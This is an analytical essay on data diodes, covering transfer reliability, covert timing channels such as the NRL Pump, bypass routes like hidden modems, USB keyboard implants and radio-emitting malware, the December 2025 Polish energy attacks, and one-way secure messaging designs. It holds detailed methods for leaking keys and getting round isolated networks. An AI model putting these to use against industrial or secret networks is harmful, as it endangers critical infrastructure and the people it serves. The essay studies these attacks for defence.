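The programs need so much extra data because packets tend to disappear in clusters. A full buffer can discard dozens in a row, including the spares if they are sent right beside the packets they protect. Story and den Besten recommend making the receiver faster before adding any spares, and sending the spares some distance from the packets they protect. Their test program needed no extra data when it used large packets, a moderate speed limit, and one part to read incoming packets while another saved them. When a single part did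 both jobs, 99.6% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 33% at half speed, so sending slowly did not always help.

These are good results, but 10,000 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. Failures can also be hard to notice. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited. A UDPcast receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. Story and den Besten note that vendors of commercial diodes do not publish reliability data, so buyers have less evidence about those products.

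### Lists carried by hand

A receiver can detect missing data. Pydiode, for example, ends each transfer with a short digital fingerprint of the data, which the receiver checks against what arrived. Someone can then take a list of the missing files to the sending side. Chan and Zhou expect people to carry feedback in a similar way when a power company analyses data sent out through a diode and decides that the equipment needs adjusting.

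This is slow, and the list is a return path. With an inbound diode, the list comes from the secret network, where malware could report files as missing when they had arrived. If the sender transmits 1,000 files and the list includes ten of them, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible lists. The choice among them can carry log₂(2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits, so four lists could take a 256-bit encryption key to a hostile program on the sending side, and the person carrying them would see only plausible file numbers.

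Asking for the whole batch again is safer because it reveals at most one bit each time. The sender could also repeat everything on a fixed schedule, as Jones and Bowersox's vote-counting computer does, so that the receiver never has to ask.

### The Pump

A device called the Pump automates acknowledgements and tries to limit what they leak. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, designed it at the US Naval Research Laboratory for sending messages from a less secret computer to a more secret one. It works like this:

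1. The less secret computer sends a message to the Pump and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer and sends back an acknowledgement, so the sender can delete its copy.
3. The Pump passes the message to the more secret computer and deletes its own copy once that computer has acknowledged it.

Messages from the secret computer stop at the Pump. But when the buffer is full, the Pump cannot accept another message until the secret computer has taken one. Malware on the secret computer can therefore fill the buffer by refusing messages, and then control when each acknowledgement reaches the sender.

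Suppose the Pump sends one acknowledgement every second, and the malware can make each one arrive either early or late within its second. Each acknowledgement then leaks one bit, so a 256-bit key gets out in 256 seconds.

The leak is a little slower if the malware has to use delays of exactly one second for a zero and two seconds for a one, because ones take longer to send. Let N(*k*) be the number of different messages that take exactly *k* seconds. The last acknowledgement took either one second or two, so

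N(*k*) = N(*k* − 1) + N(*k* − 2)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per second, so the key takes about 369 seconds to send. If the malware can also use delays of three seconds, four seconds and so on, the number of possible messages doubles every second, and the capacity returns to 1 bit per second.

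Kang and Moskowitz treat this as the worst case, but their calculation assumes that every delay is a whole multiple of the shortest one. If the malware could use delays of 1 second, 1.1 seconds, 1.2 seconds and so on, the same method gives about 2.6 bits per second, so slow acknowledgements are a weaker safeguard than they seem.

The Pump adds random delays to reduce the leak. It tracks the average time the secret computer has been taking to accept each message, and chooses delays that keep the sender at about the same pace. This barely slows normal use, because the sender would have had to wait anyway. Malware that stalls to fill the buffer raises the average, which slows its own later signals. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a buffer with room for *n* messages cuts the maximum leak rate to 1/*n* of what it was. With *n* = 100 and one acknowledgement per second, that is 0.01 bits per second,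 so the key would take about seven hours to leak.

That estimate is partly a judgement, because Kang and Moskowitz found one possible attack too complicated to analyse fully. Both were still studying the leak when Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010), in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, modelled the device in certain situations as a communication system with feedback.

An attacker who has months can easily wait seven hours. The Pump also has to be trustworthy, because only its correct operation ensures that it sends the less secret computer nothing except acknowledgements. An attacker who found a flaw in it might get far more than 0.01 bits per second. A diode avoids both problems because its return capacity is zero and it has no part that could send a reply.

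### A short list of commands

Owners of industrial equipment often want to send it occasional commands as well as read its data. *One-Way Transfer Device with Secure Reverse Channel* (Lee, Dunn and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the diode maker Fend, proposes adding a narrow return channel for this. Readings go out through one optocoupler, and requests come in through another that faces the opposite way. The return channel accepts only requests for commands on a preset list, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite without physical access to the device. A request can be as simple as "Message 2", and the protected side looks up the matching command and carries it out. In one version, the device also converts each request to an analogue voltage and back, so that no ordinary network packet can get across.

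A return path that accepts only a fixed set of requests is much safer than an open connection. If there are only 16 possible requests and the circuit that handles them is simple, an engineer can test every one. But an attacker who controls the receiving side can still send any permitted command at the worst moment, or switch a pump on and off until it breaks. Lee and colleagues give the example of a device that lets someone reset a thermostat from −14 °C to −1 °C but not to 25 °C. If the thermostat belongs to a freezer, that permitted change could spoil the contents.

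A sequence of allowed commands can also carry a hidden message. With 16 commands to choose from, each request carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Malware already inside the protected network could read new orders from harmless-looking requests. An outbound diode with no return path would have prevented this.

The application also allows much looser designs. Some would carry files or data streams, and some would replace the optical barrier with firmware, but Lee and colleagues prefer physical separation. They call one version a "two-way data diode", although a data diode is one-way by definition.

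Chan and Zhou consider it "highly uncertain" that a diode with a reverse channel keeps its advantages over a firewall. For power grids that need two-way data flow, they would rather assume that some devices are already compromised. They propose a monitor that listens to commands on the local network, compares each one with an authenticated copy from the control centre and counteracts any that are false. The monitor could catch attacks from inside, which a diode cannot, but only if the monitor itself is secure.

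### Gateways that turn round

Another approach is to use a single one-way link and reverse it from time to time. Waterfall Security sells a gateway called the FLIP that normally sends data out of an industrial network. According to Waterfall Security (2015), customers routinely reverse it several times a day to bring in antivirus and other security updates. Staff can reverse it by pressing a button on the device or by plugging into its management port and setting a schedule, according to the company's product page. The company says that Digital Bond, an outside tester, confirmed that attackers cannot control the device remotely or make it work in both directions at once.

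Even if that is right, the link still carries data both ways over a day. Malware inside could send a request in the morning and receive the reply with the afternoon's updates, if the attacker could slip it past the software that fetches them. The FLIP rules out a live session, in which an intruder types a command and sees the result immediately. That would slow a human attacker considerably, but it matters less if the malware can make its own decisions between reversals.

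### Two diodes in opposite directions

Two diodes that point in opposite directions make an ordinary two-way connection. A message can go out through one and its reply can come in through the other, even though nothing can travel backwards through either. Neither network is therefore safe from the other's influence.

Vendors sell pairs of one-way gateways for remote control. Waterfall Security's *Hardware Enforced Remote Access HERA Under the Hood* describes a product in which one gateway sends pictures of the screen to a distant engineer and the other brings back encrypted keystrokes and mouse movements. The company argues that an attacker who took over both of the product's internet-facing processors could interrupt the session but not forge keystrokes, because those processors do not hold the encryption keys.

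This is a sensible design, but its protection against forged input comes from cryptography, so it depends on what the attacker can compute. The engineer's computer must also be able to produce valid keystrokes, so an attacker who controls it may not need to forge anything. Keystrokes are powerful input, since anyone who can type on a computer can usually write a program on it.

NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) argues that a pair of diodes, one in each direction, leaves an attacker less to exploit than a single two-way connection and gives defenders fixed points to monitor for anything unusual. For instance, one route might accept only PDF files while the other lets out only email. NCC Group, a security company that then owned the diode maker Fox-IT, acknowledges that using a pair may seem counterintuitive.

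NCC Group is probably right that a pair of diodes, one in each direction, is easier to monitor than a firewall that handles all traffic in both directions. A program that checks only incoming PDFs can be simpler, and anything else on that route is immediately suspicious. But NCC Group also says the pair needs strong filtering, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the filters can communicate both ways. The hardware still keeps each link one-way, but it no longer guarantees confidentiality or integrity.

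### The attack on Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers sabotaged energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber incident team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

Each farm had a device that combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote staff. The device was open to the internet and required only a password to log in. The attackers used it to reach the substations that connect the farms to the grid, where they loaded corrupt software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely.

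OPSWAT's *Breaking the Attack Chain* argues that data diodes could have changed the outcome, because attackers who had taken over the VPN still could not have sent anything to equipment behind a diode. This is true of attacks through the VPN. OPSWAT adds that some monitoring systems never need to send commands back, but CERT Polska reports that the Polish substations used their outside connections for supervisory control by the grid operator and remote maintenance as well as monitoring. An outbound diode would have suited monitoring, which only sends data out, but the other two uses need incoming traffic.

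The substations normally have no staff on site, so with an outbound diode on every connection, the grid operator would have had to send someone to operate a switch. The diodes would have protected the equipment from damage, but only by permanently removing the remote control that the attack took away.

A more practical plan would have been to put a diode on the internet connection, give up remote maintenance and leave the grid operator's link two-way. That would have blocked the route the attackers used at the farms. It would have done less for the large heating plant, where the attackers tried to wipe computers on the organisation's internal network. Office staff need two-way email and web access, so a diode could not simply have replaced the firewall there. Security software on the computers detected and blocked the wiping program.

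An attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, shows the danger of leaving the operator's link open. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm that used a mobile router to communicate with the grid operator over a private mobile network. The attackers got into the router, searched the private network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. They used it to enter the plant's control network, explored for a week and then stopped the controllers, shutting down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored operations quickly enough that no customers lost heat.

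A diode in place of the plant's own VPN would have made no difference, because the attackers did not enter through that VPN. A diode on the wind farm's internet connection would have stopped them earlier. But devices on the private network could all contact one another, so the plant would have depended on every other site being equally careful.

The grid operator had already tried to restrict its return path by requiring communication with the substation controller to use a serial link and a specialised industrial protocol. This makes it harder to attack the operator from a hijacked substation. The wind farm complied, but its router also had an ordinary network port for administration, and the attackers used that instead.

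The best place for a diode at the heating plant would have been between the control network and the controller on the mobile network. Whether one was practical there depends on what the grid operator needed from the plant. If it needed only readings, an outbound diode would have stopped this attack even with the default password in place. CERT Polska does not say whether the operator also sent commands. Its recommendations, which would work in either case, include changing default passwords, preventing devices on a private mobile network from contacting one another, and allowing only listed connections into the control network. These measures would probably have stopped these attackers, but unlike a diode, they depend on software that a more capable attacker might defeat.

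## How can a network behind a working diode still be reached?

A data diode secures only one link, so to isolate a network, the owner has to close every other route too. The attackers at the smaller Polish heating plant came in through a private mobile network, so replacing the plant's VPN with a diode would not have kept them out.

The diagram below shows an imaginary plant with an outbound diode. An arrow from one item to another means that the first can influence the second.

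```
attacker <-----> office network <---[diode]--- control network
   |                                                  ^
   +------------> forgotten modem --------------------+
```

Without the bottom row, the attacker could take over the office network but could go no further, because no arrow leads from there to the control network. The modem provides a route around the diode, even though the diode still works.

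The owner can test any such diagram by drawing a closed line around the protected network. Every arrow that crosses the line must point outwards if the diode is outbound, or inwards if it is inbound. A single arrow in the wrong direction breaks the guarantee, whether it represents a cable, a radio signal, a USB stick or a new computer in its box. Stevens warned that replacing the diode with an ordinary connection would leave the better-controlled network only as well protected as the other one. Adding an ordinary connection beside the diode has the same effect.

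Suppose a plant has 19 possible routes besides its main network link, and each has an independent 99% chance of being closed. The chance that all 19 are closed is 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83. If a firewall on the main link has a 70% chance of holding, the plant has a 0.70 × 0.83 ≈ 58% chance of keeping the attacker out. A perfect diode would raise that to 83%, and only securing the other 19 routes better could raise it further.

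On Story and den Besten's test bench, an ordinary cable joined the same two computers as the diode, so data could also travel in the direction the diode blocked. Software settings kept the test data on the diode, and they checked this by watching the lights on the media converters. The lights showed that data was crossing the diode, but not whether anything else was crossing the cable.

### A hidden keyboard

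Gleeson and Donovan built a copy of their research reactor's diode and looked for a way round it. The diode only lets data out, so they needed another way to get commands in. They noticed that even the most protected systems at a nuclear site receive new peripheral devices from time to time. Many computers can block USB drives, but almost all accept a keyboard.

A small USB device, made from spare parts that its makers' organisation already owned, fits out of sight inside a computer's case. It has a mobile-phone module and imitates a keyboard and mouse. An attacker can send it text messages from anywhere, which the device converts into keystrokes on the protected computer.

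An attacker who also controls the diode's receiving side then has a two-way connection, sending commands by phone and reading the answers the protected computer sends out through the diode. The phone link is slow, since a text message holds 160 characters and a 16,000-character program would take 100 of them. But the attacker would not need to send much, because the diode could return the results at full speed.

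Gleeson and Donovan point out that the same device would also work on a network behind an air gap. But the attacker there would have to type without seeing the results or find another way to get data out. An outbound diode therefore somewhat helps an attacker who already has a way in.

For the attack to work, the attacker has to intercept a new computer on its way to the site and hide the device inside. Staff then have to trust the computer when it arrives and leave it permanently logged in, and there has to be a phone signal. Gleeson and Donovan built the device and its software, but they describe the full two-way connection as something an advanced attacker could achieve with persistence, and they do not report using it on the reactor's own network. Staff could prevent the attack by opening the case of every new computer or by locking its screen when nobody is using it.

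They conclude that an optical data diode is "a provably secure device for its purpose", which is to protect a single link. Outside input can still reach the network by other means, so the site needs the same careful habits as one with an air gap. This seems right, although careful habits are a much less certain protection than a link that lacks the hardware to carry data the other way.

Their device also casts doubt on the claim in Waterfall Security's *4096 Bits to Hack a Nuclear Reactor* that a hacker, "no matter how sophisticated", cannot remotely penetrate a plant protected by the company's gateways. Once somebody has touched the equipment a single time to plant a phone module, the attacker can work from another country, although the word "remotely" seems to exclude attacks by people on site.

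### Computers as radios

Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security company FoxGuard Solutions, tried to defeat data diodes because they had a reputation for being unhackable. According to Archer News' *Trying to break the "unbreakable"*, Elkins built a portable model of a nuclear power plant with a home-made diode that let data pass only from a computer inside the plant to one outside. Elkins put malware on both computers that made them act as tiny radios, able to send and receive. Elkins then switched off the model reactor's cooling fan with signals sent through the air, bypassing the diode.

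The radio link worked only if malware was already inside the plant, brought in by some other means such as a USB stick. The link then let the attacker keep sending orders to that malware. This is a serious gain for the attacker, because malware behind an outbound diode would otherwise have to follow a plan made in advance.

Archer News asked three vendors about the attack. Owl Cyber Defense and Waterfall Security both replied that their products are more complex than Elkins's diode and are not vulnerable. But complexity would not by itself stop a radio signal, and it is an odd defence for a device valued mainly for its simplicity. The Swedish vendor Advenica gave a better answer, saying that it had allowed for this kind of attack in its design and advised customers to do the same in their own systems. Customers' precautions matter because the signal can pass between the computers on either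 side of any diode.

Elkins's diode was not an exact copy of one from a real plant, so the experiment does not show that any commercial product would fail. Archer News gives no distance or data rate for the radio link. The power of a radio signal in open space falls with the square of the distance, so moving two computers from 10 centimetres to 10 metres apart cuts the received power by a factor of about 10,000. The longer fibre needed to connect them costs little. Elkins still recommends data diodes, and says that owners who recognise the danger can reduce it.

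Some modems and routers leak data even without malware. Researchers have found that their status lights flicker in step with the data passing through them, so anyone with a light sensor and a clear view could read it. Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves, heat and sound, which malware can vary to send a message. These emissions mainly threaten networks that hold secrets, because they carry data outwards, past an inbound diode. An attacker targeting a control network this way would also need something inside it that could pick up a signal, as Elkins had. Air gaps have the same weakness, and the usual remedies are shielding, distance and covered windows.

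### Routes missing from the drawings

Scott claimed that diodes are immune to misconfiguration, but the rest of the site still has many settings that can be wrong and some connections that its owner may not know about. The best-documented cases come from sites with firewalls, but most of the routes would also have bypassed a diode.

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command (2025) inspected Chinese-made cranes that load and unload ships at American ports in 11 missions. One crane had a cellular modem that did not appear on its electrical drawings. The modem was on the spreader, the part that grips the container, and gave access to a computer with full control of the spreader. Anyone who got in through the modem would have bypassed all the network's security and monitoring, and could probably have overridden the crane's operator. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported another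 modem in a port's server room, which also housed the cranes' firewall.

Nobody has established who installed the modems. According to The Record's *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says*, congressional investigators found that the ports had not asked for the modems, which were meant to collect usage data. The Watch (2024) reports that the cranes' maker, ZPMC, denied responsibility, and that the ports' trade association knew of no security breach involving the cranes. The Coast Guard teams saw no malicious activity either, but on most of their missions they were looking for weaknesses rather than intruders. An unexplained modem is dangerous even if it was installed for an innocent reason, because an attacker can still use it.

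The teams also found modems in the cranes' lifts that let a trapped person call for help. These modems did not appear to be digitally connected to the cranes' internal systems. An inspector therefore has to find each modem and trace what it is connected to.

Technicians often install their own remote access to a crane's main computers, which are as high up as the top of a 20-storey building, to avoid climbing the stairs when the lift is slow or unavailable. Some newer cranes also come with a wireless controller that can override the operator in the cabin. The controller is a legitimate feature with its own security controls, but someone who checked only the cables would miss it.

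A device with two network connections can join networks that look separate in a site's drawings. Milne (2025), in *Fully segregated networks*, describes a security test at an energy site whose drawings showed several networks with well-configured firewalls between them. A GPS clock was connected to two of the networks and still had its default password, so the testers could log in from one network and continue into the other. Some of the site's industrial controllers also had second connections. Neither the site's engineers nor the controllers' maker knew that these connections accepted remote logins, and the maker at first denied that it was possible.

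Equipment suppliers had their own remote connections to the site, and some of their machines were on the same network as the clock. An attacker who broke into a supplier could have gone through the clock to an engineer's workstation, and from there to the system that responds to unsafe conditions. Replacing the firewall between the clock's two networks with a diode would not have closed the route through the clock. A diode in front of the safety system could have blocked the last step, but would also have stopped engineers from using that workstation to configure the system.

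Milne says the weaknesses at this site are among the most common that testers find. CISA (2025) likewise reported too little separation between office and industrial networks after searching for intruders. In 2003, the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through such a route, a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, although the reactor was already shut down.

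### Staff

People can carry data past a diode without any connection. In its study, The Hague Security Delta warns that staff can still print documents, copy secrets onto a USB stick or plug in an infected one. It rates a data diode as "100% secure" and also as vulnerable to "bad user behavior", which makes sense if the first rating is about the link and the second is about the site. It knew of no reported case in which anyone had bypassed or exploited a data diode. This is only mildly reassuring about the devices, because they were not widely used and many of their owners were military or intelligence bodies that seldom publicise break-ins.

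Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated network, reached Iran's nuclear site at Natanz on an infected USB drive and caused centrifuges there to break down. The malware contained its own instructions, so it did not need an outside connection to do damage. The person who carries such a drive may be a spy or an honest engineer whose laptop was infected somewhere else.

For networks that hold secrets, the danger is that staff will carry data out. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of files from classified systems onto discs and passed them to WikiLeaks. Manning had permission to read the files and physical access to the computers, so an inbound diode would not have stopped her.

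Some staff break the rules without meaning to harm the site. In *Enhancing Global Cybersecurity Capacity at Nuclear Facilities*, Stoutland, Dumbacher and Miller list two cases in which employees at nuclear sites used internet-connected computers to mine cryptocurrency. The first was in 2018 at a Russian nuclear centre in Sarov, where employees used a supercomputer, and the second was in 2019 at the South Ukraine nuclear power plant. SecurityWeek, a security news site, gives a milder account of the Ukrainian case, in which workers brought their own machines into an administrative building and ran them on the plant's electricity. Even so, the operation exposed sensitive information, and some of the troops guarding the plant may have helped. Neither account mentions reactor controls, but the cases show that employees of a nuclear site will make forbidden connections for ordinary reasons, and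 that guards may not stop them.

Staff may also bypass a diode to make repairs. OPSWAT admits that staff sometimes plug in a temporary two-way link. They might do this when a machine fails at night and the only person who can fix it is abroad. An ordinary gigabit connection can carry 450 gigabytes in an hour. Any malware that arrives in that hour remains after staff unplug the cable, and if the site has an outbound diode, the malware can send data to its author through it.

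### Can inspectors find the other routes?

Defenders of data diodes reply that all these failures were faults in the site, not the diode. This is true, since none of them involved data going backwards through a diode. A presentation from CSIAC (2021), a US defence information centre, promotes diodes with the slogan "Data goes out, nothing gets in". The slogan is accurate for the link, even if the network also has a modem. The defenders add that an owner can look for modems, spare cables and second network connections because they are physical objects.

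The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already has inspectors who do this. Under its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), a small team spends a week at each power plant every three years. The team can examine one-way devices as well as firewalls, and it checks how the plant controls portable drives and new equipment. The procedure lists wired and wireless connections, physical access, portable media and the supply chain as paths an attacker might take, which covers most of the routes described above.

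However, the procedure allows only about 70 hours per site and requires a sample of three critical systems. If a plant had 100 such systems and one of them had a hidden connection, a random sample of three would include it only 3% of the time. Inspectors improve their chances of finding a serious mistake by concentrating on important systems and recorded changes instead of choosing at random, but a modem that nobody recorded won't be on the list of changes. Plants also have to review their own controls, usually at least every two years, but they too check only a sample.

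A plant can shorten the inspection by demonstrating a realistic attack on a virtual copy of its network, but the copy has to "reasonably match" the real one. If engineers build the copy from drawings like those at the energy site Milne describes, it will leave out the connections they don't know about, and the test will not find them.

NRC OIG (2026), the regulator's inspector general, found other problems with the inspections. The guidance is unclear, the rules for keeping up training qualifications are poorly defined, and some of the work is redundant. Better management could fix these problems, but even a well-run inspection is not meant to establish certainty. The rules require "high assurance" that a plant is safe from cyberattack, which the NRC treats as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

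The defenders' reply is therefore correct but only partly reassuring. An inspector can check a diode by examining one known device, but checking a site means searching for things that may not appear in any record, and the result can be out of date as soon as somebody plugs in a cable.

Hidden connections are easier to find if the protected network is small. NCC Group names complexity as the main factor that undermines security boundaries. A locked room with five computers has far fewer places to hide a modem than a port full of cranes. An owner who wants to rely on a diode should put as little as possible behind it.

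## Can a system be built that needs only one-way flow?

A data diode cannot stop hostile data from taking over the computer that receives it, and it does nothing about other connections. A designer can address both problems by putting only one machine behind the diode, assuming that attackers will take it over, and designing the system so that a takeover gains them little unless they can send data back. Story proposes such a system for journalists, politicians and others whose private messages a government might want to read.

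### A phone that cannot read its messages

Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation have the keys to read it. A government that intercepts the messages on the way sees scrambled data, so it may use spyware to take over one person's phone, where the app has already decrypted the messages. The spyware often arrives through the messaging app. Apple's Lockdown Mode makes this harder by blocking many kinds of attachment and messages from new numbers, but some people need those functions. Story points out that such settings cannot stop spyware completely.

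Story's design splits the app between two devices. The phone stays online to send and receive messages, and a laptop with its radios, speakers and USB ports disabled decrypts and displays them. An inbound diode carries data from the phone to the laptop.

The design relies on public-key encryption, which uses a pair of matching keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. Suppose Alice wants to use the system with Signal. Her laptop generates the two keys, keeps the private one, and displays the public one as a QR code. She scans the code with her phone, which registers the public key with Signal's servers so that her contacts' apps can use it.

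When Bob sends Alice a message, the following happens:

1. Bob's app encrypts the message with Alice's public key.
2. The app encrypts the result again in Signal's usual way and sends it.
3. Alice's phone removes Signal's layer of encryption, but cannot remove the layer underneath.
4. The phone sends the message through the diode.
5. The laptop decrypts the message with the private key and displays it.

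Spyware on the phone can copy the message at the third step but cannot read it. If an attacker sends Alice a malicious attachment, her phone cannot open that either, so the attachment does nothing until it reaches the laptop. There it may exploit a flaw and take over the machine, gaining access to all her messages and the private key. But the laptop's only network connection is the diode, which carries nothing out.

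Alice writes her reply on the phone. If Bob uses the system too, the app encrypts the reply with his public key before sending it through Signal. The phone encrypts its own copy with Alice's public key, so it can no longer read that copy. When she next connects the laptop, the phone passes the copy through the diode, and the reply appears in the conversation.

The diode guards only against malware on the laptop. If spyware controls the phone, only encryption keeps incoming messages secret, and a good enough mathematician might break it.

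All the messages Alice receives also depend on one private key. Signal normally changes its keys during a conversation, so that a stolen key does not unlock older messages. Story says the design keeps this property because it does not change Signal's protocol. That is true against someone tapping the network, but spyware on the phone has access to messages once Signal has removed its layer of encryption, and could store them for years. One common type of private key is only 32 bytes long, so a tiny leak from the laptop could then unlock them all. Alice could limit the damage by changing the key often, but she would have to take a new public key out of the laptop each time.

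### What still leaks

Spyware on Alice's phone can see whom she writes to and read her replies as she types. Story expects the spyware to have only a short time to do this, because the app encrypts each reply before storing it and spyware often does not survive a restart.

However, Alice's contacts write her incoming messages on their own phones, so an attacker who infects Bob's phone can read everything he writes to her. If Bob does not use the system, the attacker can read the whole conversation. If Alice and her 20 contacts all use it, an attacker would have to infect 21 phones to read everything they write to each other. Story suggests that some of the phones could be decoys that record any attack.

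An attacker who infects Alice's phone before she sets up the system can register their own public key in place of hers. Bob's app would then encrypt his messages with the attacker's key. The attacker could read them and re-encrypt them with Alice's real key, so her laptop would display them as normal. Alice and Bob could detect the swap by meeting to compare the key in Bob's app with the one on her laptop. Story mentions only a swap before set-up, but an attacker could presumably try one later too, so Bob's app should warn him whenever the key changes.

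Malware on the laptop cannot transmit, but it can display a QR code with a message asking Alice to scan it. A large code holds nearly 3,000 bytes, far more than a private key needs. Alice might not find the request odd, because she scanned a code on the same screen during set-up. SecureDrop's *Working with Documents*, guidance for journalists who receive files from anonymous sources, warns them never to use a networked device to scan a code in a document.

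People at high risk fall for this sort of trick. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) describes how an account called "Signal Support" told German politicians, officials and journalists that their accounts were in danger, and asked them to enter a code and PIN. Those who did let the attackers take over their accounts and read incoming messages. One victim was a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. In June the FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal the recovery keys for high-risk users' Signal backups (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*). Story's design would help against the fake support account, because the attackers would receive messages that only the victim's laptop could decrypt. They would also have to get the victim's contacts to accept a new key.

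The laptop can also leak data through light, sound, heat or radio waves, and the phone beside it has a camera, a microphone and several radios that spyware may control. In *GROKYA*, a thesis about a home server for personal data, Farinha (2015) tested whether heat could carry data between two small computers in the same box and judged it very unlikely. Radio was a greater concern because software can make that model of computer broadcast an FM signal. Farinha therefore wrapped one of the two computers in copper fabric.

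A more capable attacker would do better at most of these, but not all:

| Route | Does a cleverer attacker do better? | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic out of the laptop | No, because the hardware is missing | The diode |
| Key swapped before set-up | Only if nobody compares keys | Comparing keys in person |
| Light, sound, heat and radio | Yes, up to a limit set by the equipment | Shielding and distance |
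| Typing on an infected phone | Yes, at infecting the phone | Typing on an isolated computer |
| Encrypted messages copied from the phone | Yes, at breaking the encryption | A one-time pad |
| Tricking Alice into scanning a code | Yes, at persuasion | Nothing reliable |

Alice herself is another return path, which Story does not list, because she reads the laptop and then types on the phone. Malware on the laptop could forge a message from Bob that asks for the name of a source, and she might type the answer into an infected phone. The malware could also send data through the timing of her replies, by showing some messages at once and holding others back for ten minutes. Spyware on the phone could measure the time between each message's arrival and Alice's reply, and read a one or a zero from the delay. At one bit per reply, a 256-bit key would take 256 replies, and in practice more, because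 people are often slow to answer for their own reasons.

### Three computers and two diodes

Tinfoil Chat (TFC), free software by the Finnish developer Markus Ottela, also protects what the user writes. Ottela (2019), in *TFC*, describes splitting the work between an isolated computer for writing, an isolated computer for reading and an ordinary one that connects to the internet:

```
Source Computer --[diode]--> Networked Computer --[diode]--> Destination Computer
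(write, encrypt)             (send, receive)                 (decrypt, read)
```

The left diode is outbound and stops anything on the internet from infecting the Source Computer. The right diode is inbound, so malware that reaches the Destination Computer cannot send messages or keys back. The Networked Computer handles only encrypted messages and public keys, so an attacker who takes it over cannot read what the user writes, whereas spyware on Alice's phone could.

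The Source Computer still holds secrets on the sending side of a diode. In *Tinfoil Chat (TFC)* (2026), an introduction posted under the username maqp, Ottela accepts that a Source Computer infected during installation could send out its keys. So the computer has to be clean when its owner isolates it. After that, the diode prevents infection through the link.

TFC can also hide when the user is writing. In an optional mode, the Source Computer sends a steady stream of noise packets and inserts real messages among them. Ottela designed this to hide the user's habits from an attacker who controls the Networked Computer, but it should also stop malware on the Destination Computer from signalling through the timing of replies. While the stream is running, the user can write to only one person or group, because switching to another would reveal that somebody was at the computer.

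A convenience feature can reopen a return path. Ottela added a command, /rr, to help with dropped packets, but later warned in the *Tinfoil Chat (TFC)* thread that attackers could use it to leak keys slowly. Ottela told people with diodes to stop using the command and promised to remove it. A hand-carried list of missing files poses the same risk.

TFC also has a version without diodes, which runs the three programs in separate compartments of one computer. Ottela considers it less secure, partly because the receiving compartment can signal that its queue is full. That gives malware a covert channel much like the one in the Pump.

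### The price

Story's system needs a second device and a diode that costs about $70 in parts. For TFC, Ottela estimates $7 to $16 for each adapter that connects a computer to the diodes, and $20 to $30 for the other components. With one adapter per computer, the total is between $40 and $80, plus two computers used only for TFC. The user also has to learn basic soldering. Ottela will not sell finished diodes, because an intelligence agency could intercept the parcel and swap them. Nobody has audited the software, because there is no money to pay for an audit.

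According to TFC's *FAQ*, a well-built unit carries about one megabit per second, so a five-megabyte photo takes 40 seconds. The manual work is a bigger drawback than the speed. To add a contact, the user reads a long key from the Networked Computer's screen and types it into the Source Computer, which takes a minute or two. Automating this would give attackers a way to infect the Source Computer. Ottela wants to add ML-KEM, a newer system designed to resist quantum computers, but its largest public keys are 28 times the size of the present ones, so typing one might take half an hour. People who can meet may exchange secret keys on a new storage drive instead.

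The user cannot forward or quote a message without retyping it. To forward a document safely, the user has to print it from the Destination Computer and scan it into the Source Computer.

Story's system is easier to use because Alice still types on her phone. But it gives full protection only if her contacts' apps can encrypt with her public key, which in practice requires Signal's developers to adopt the system. If they don't, Alice could run a modified app that encrypts each message with her public key as soon as it arrives. Her phone would still avoid opening hostile attachments, but spyware already on it could read messages as they came in. Story's laboratory has assembled the hardware, but its messaging screens are still mock-ups.

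The FAQ calls TFC "a step back in usability", but argues that an easier app is not enough if it does not stop the adversary. That argument is convincing for someone an intelligence agency has singled out, but most people are better off with an ordinary encrypted app that their friends will use. Story notes that spyware has not been suitable for mass surveillance, because widely used exploits are more likely to be discovered and fixed.

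### Matching the need to the guarantee

A diode's guarantee is enough for a whole system only if the owner can do without the protection it doesn't give. An inbound diode doesn't stop attackers from corrupting the receiving side, so the owner has to be able to tolerate that. An outbound diode doesn't stop secrets from leaking out of the sending side, so that side should hold none. In either case, the owner still has to close the routes that bypass the diode.

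Alice's laptop fits this rule fairly well. An attacker could wipe it or fill it with forged messages, which might be dangerous if she acted on them, but she bought the system to keep her messages secret. An inbound diode would not suit a computer that controls a hospital's drug pumps, because a corrupted dose could kill a patient. An outbound diode suits a vote-counting computer if it holds only results that officials are about to publish. TFC's Source Computer breaks the rule by holding keys on the sending side, so its security depends heavily on a clean installation.

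Other systems cannot follow the rule because their purpose is to answer requests. Farinha's home server was meant to collect data about its owner's life and sell companies useful conclusions without handing over the data. Farinha put the most private data on a second computer behind a diode and sealed that computer in epoxy resin. But the data was of little use if it could never leave, so Farinha proposed letting data travel both ways under the control of a thin layer of software. An attacker who found a flaw in that layer could take the private data out.

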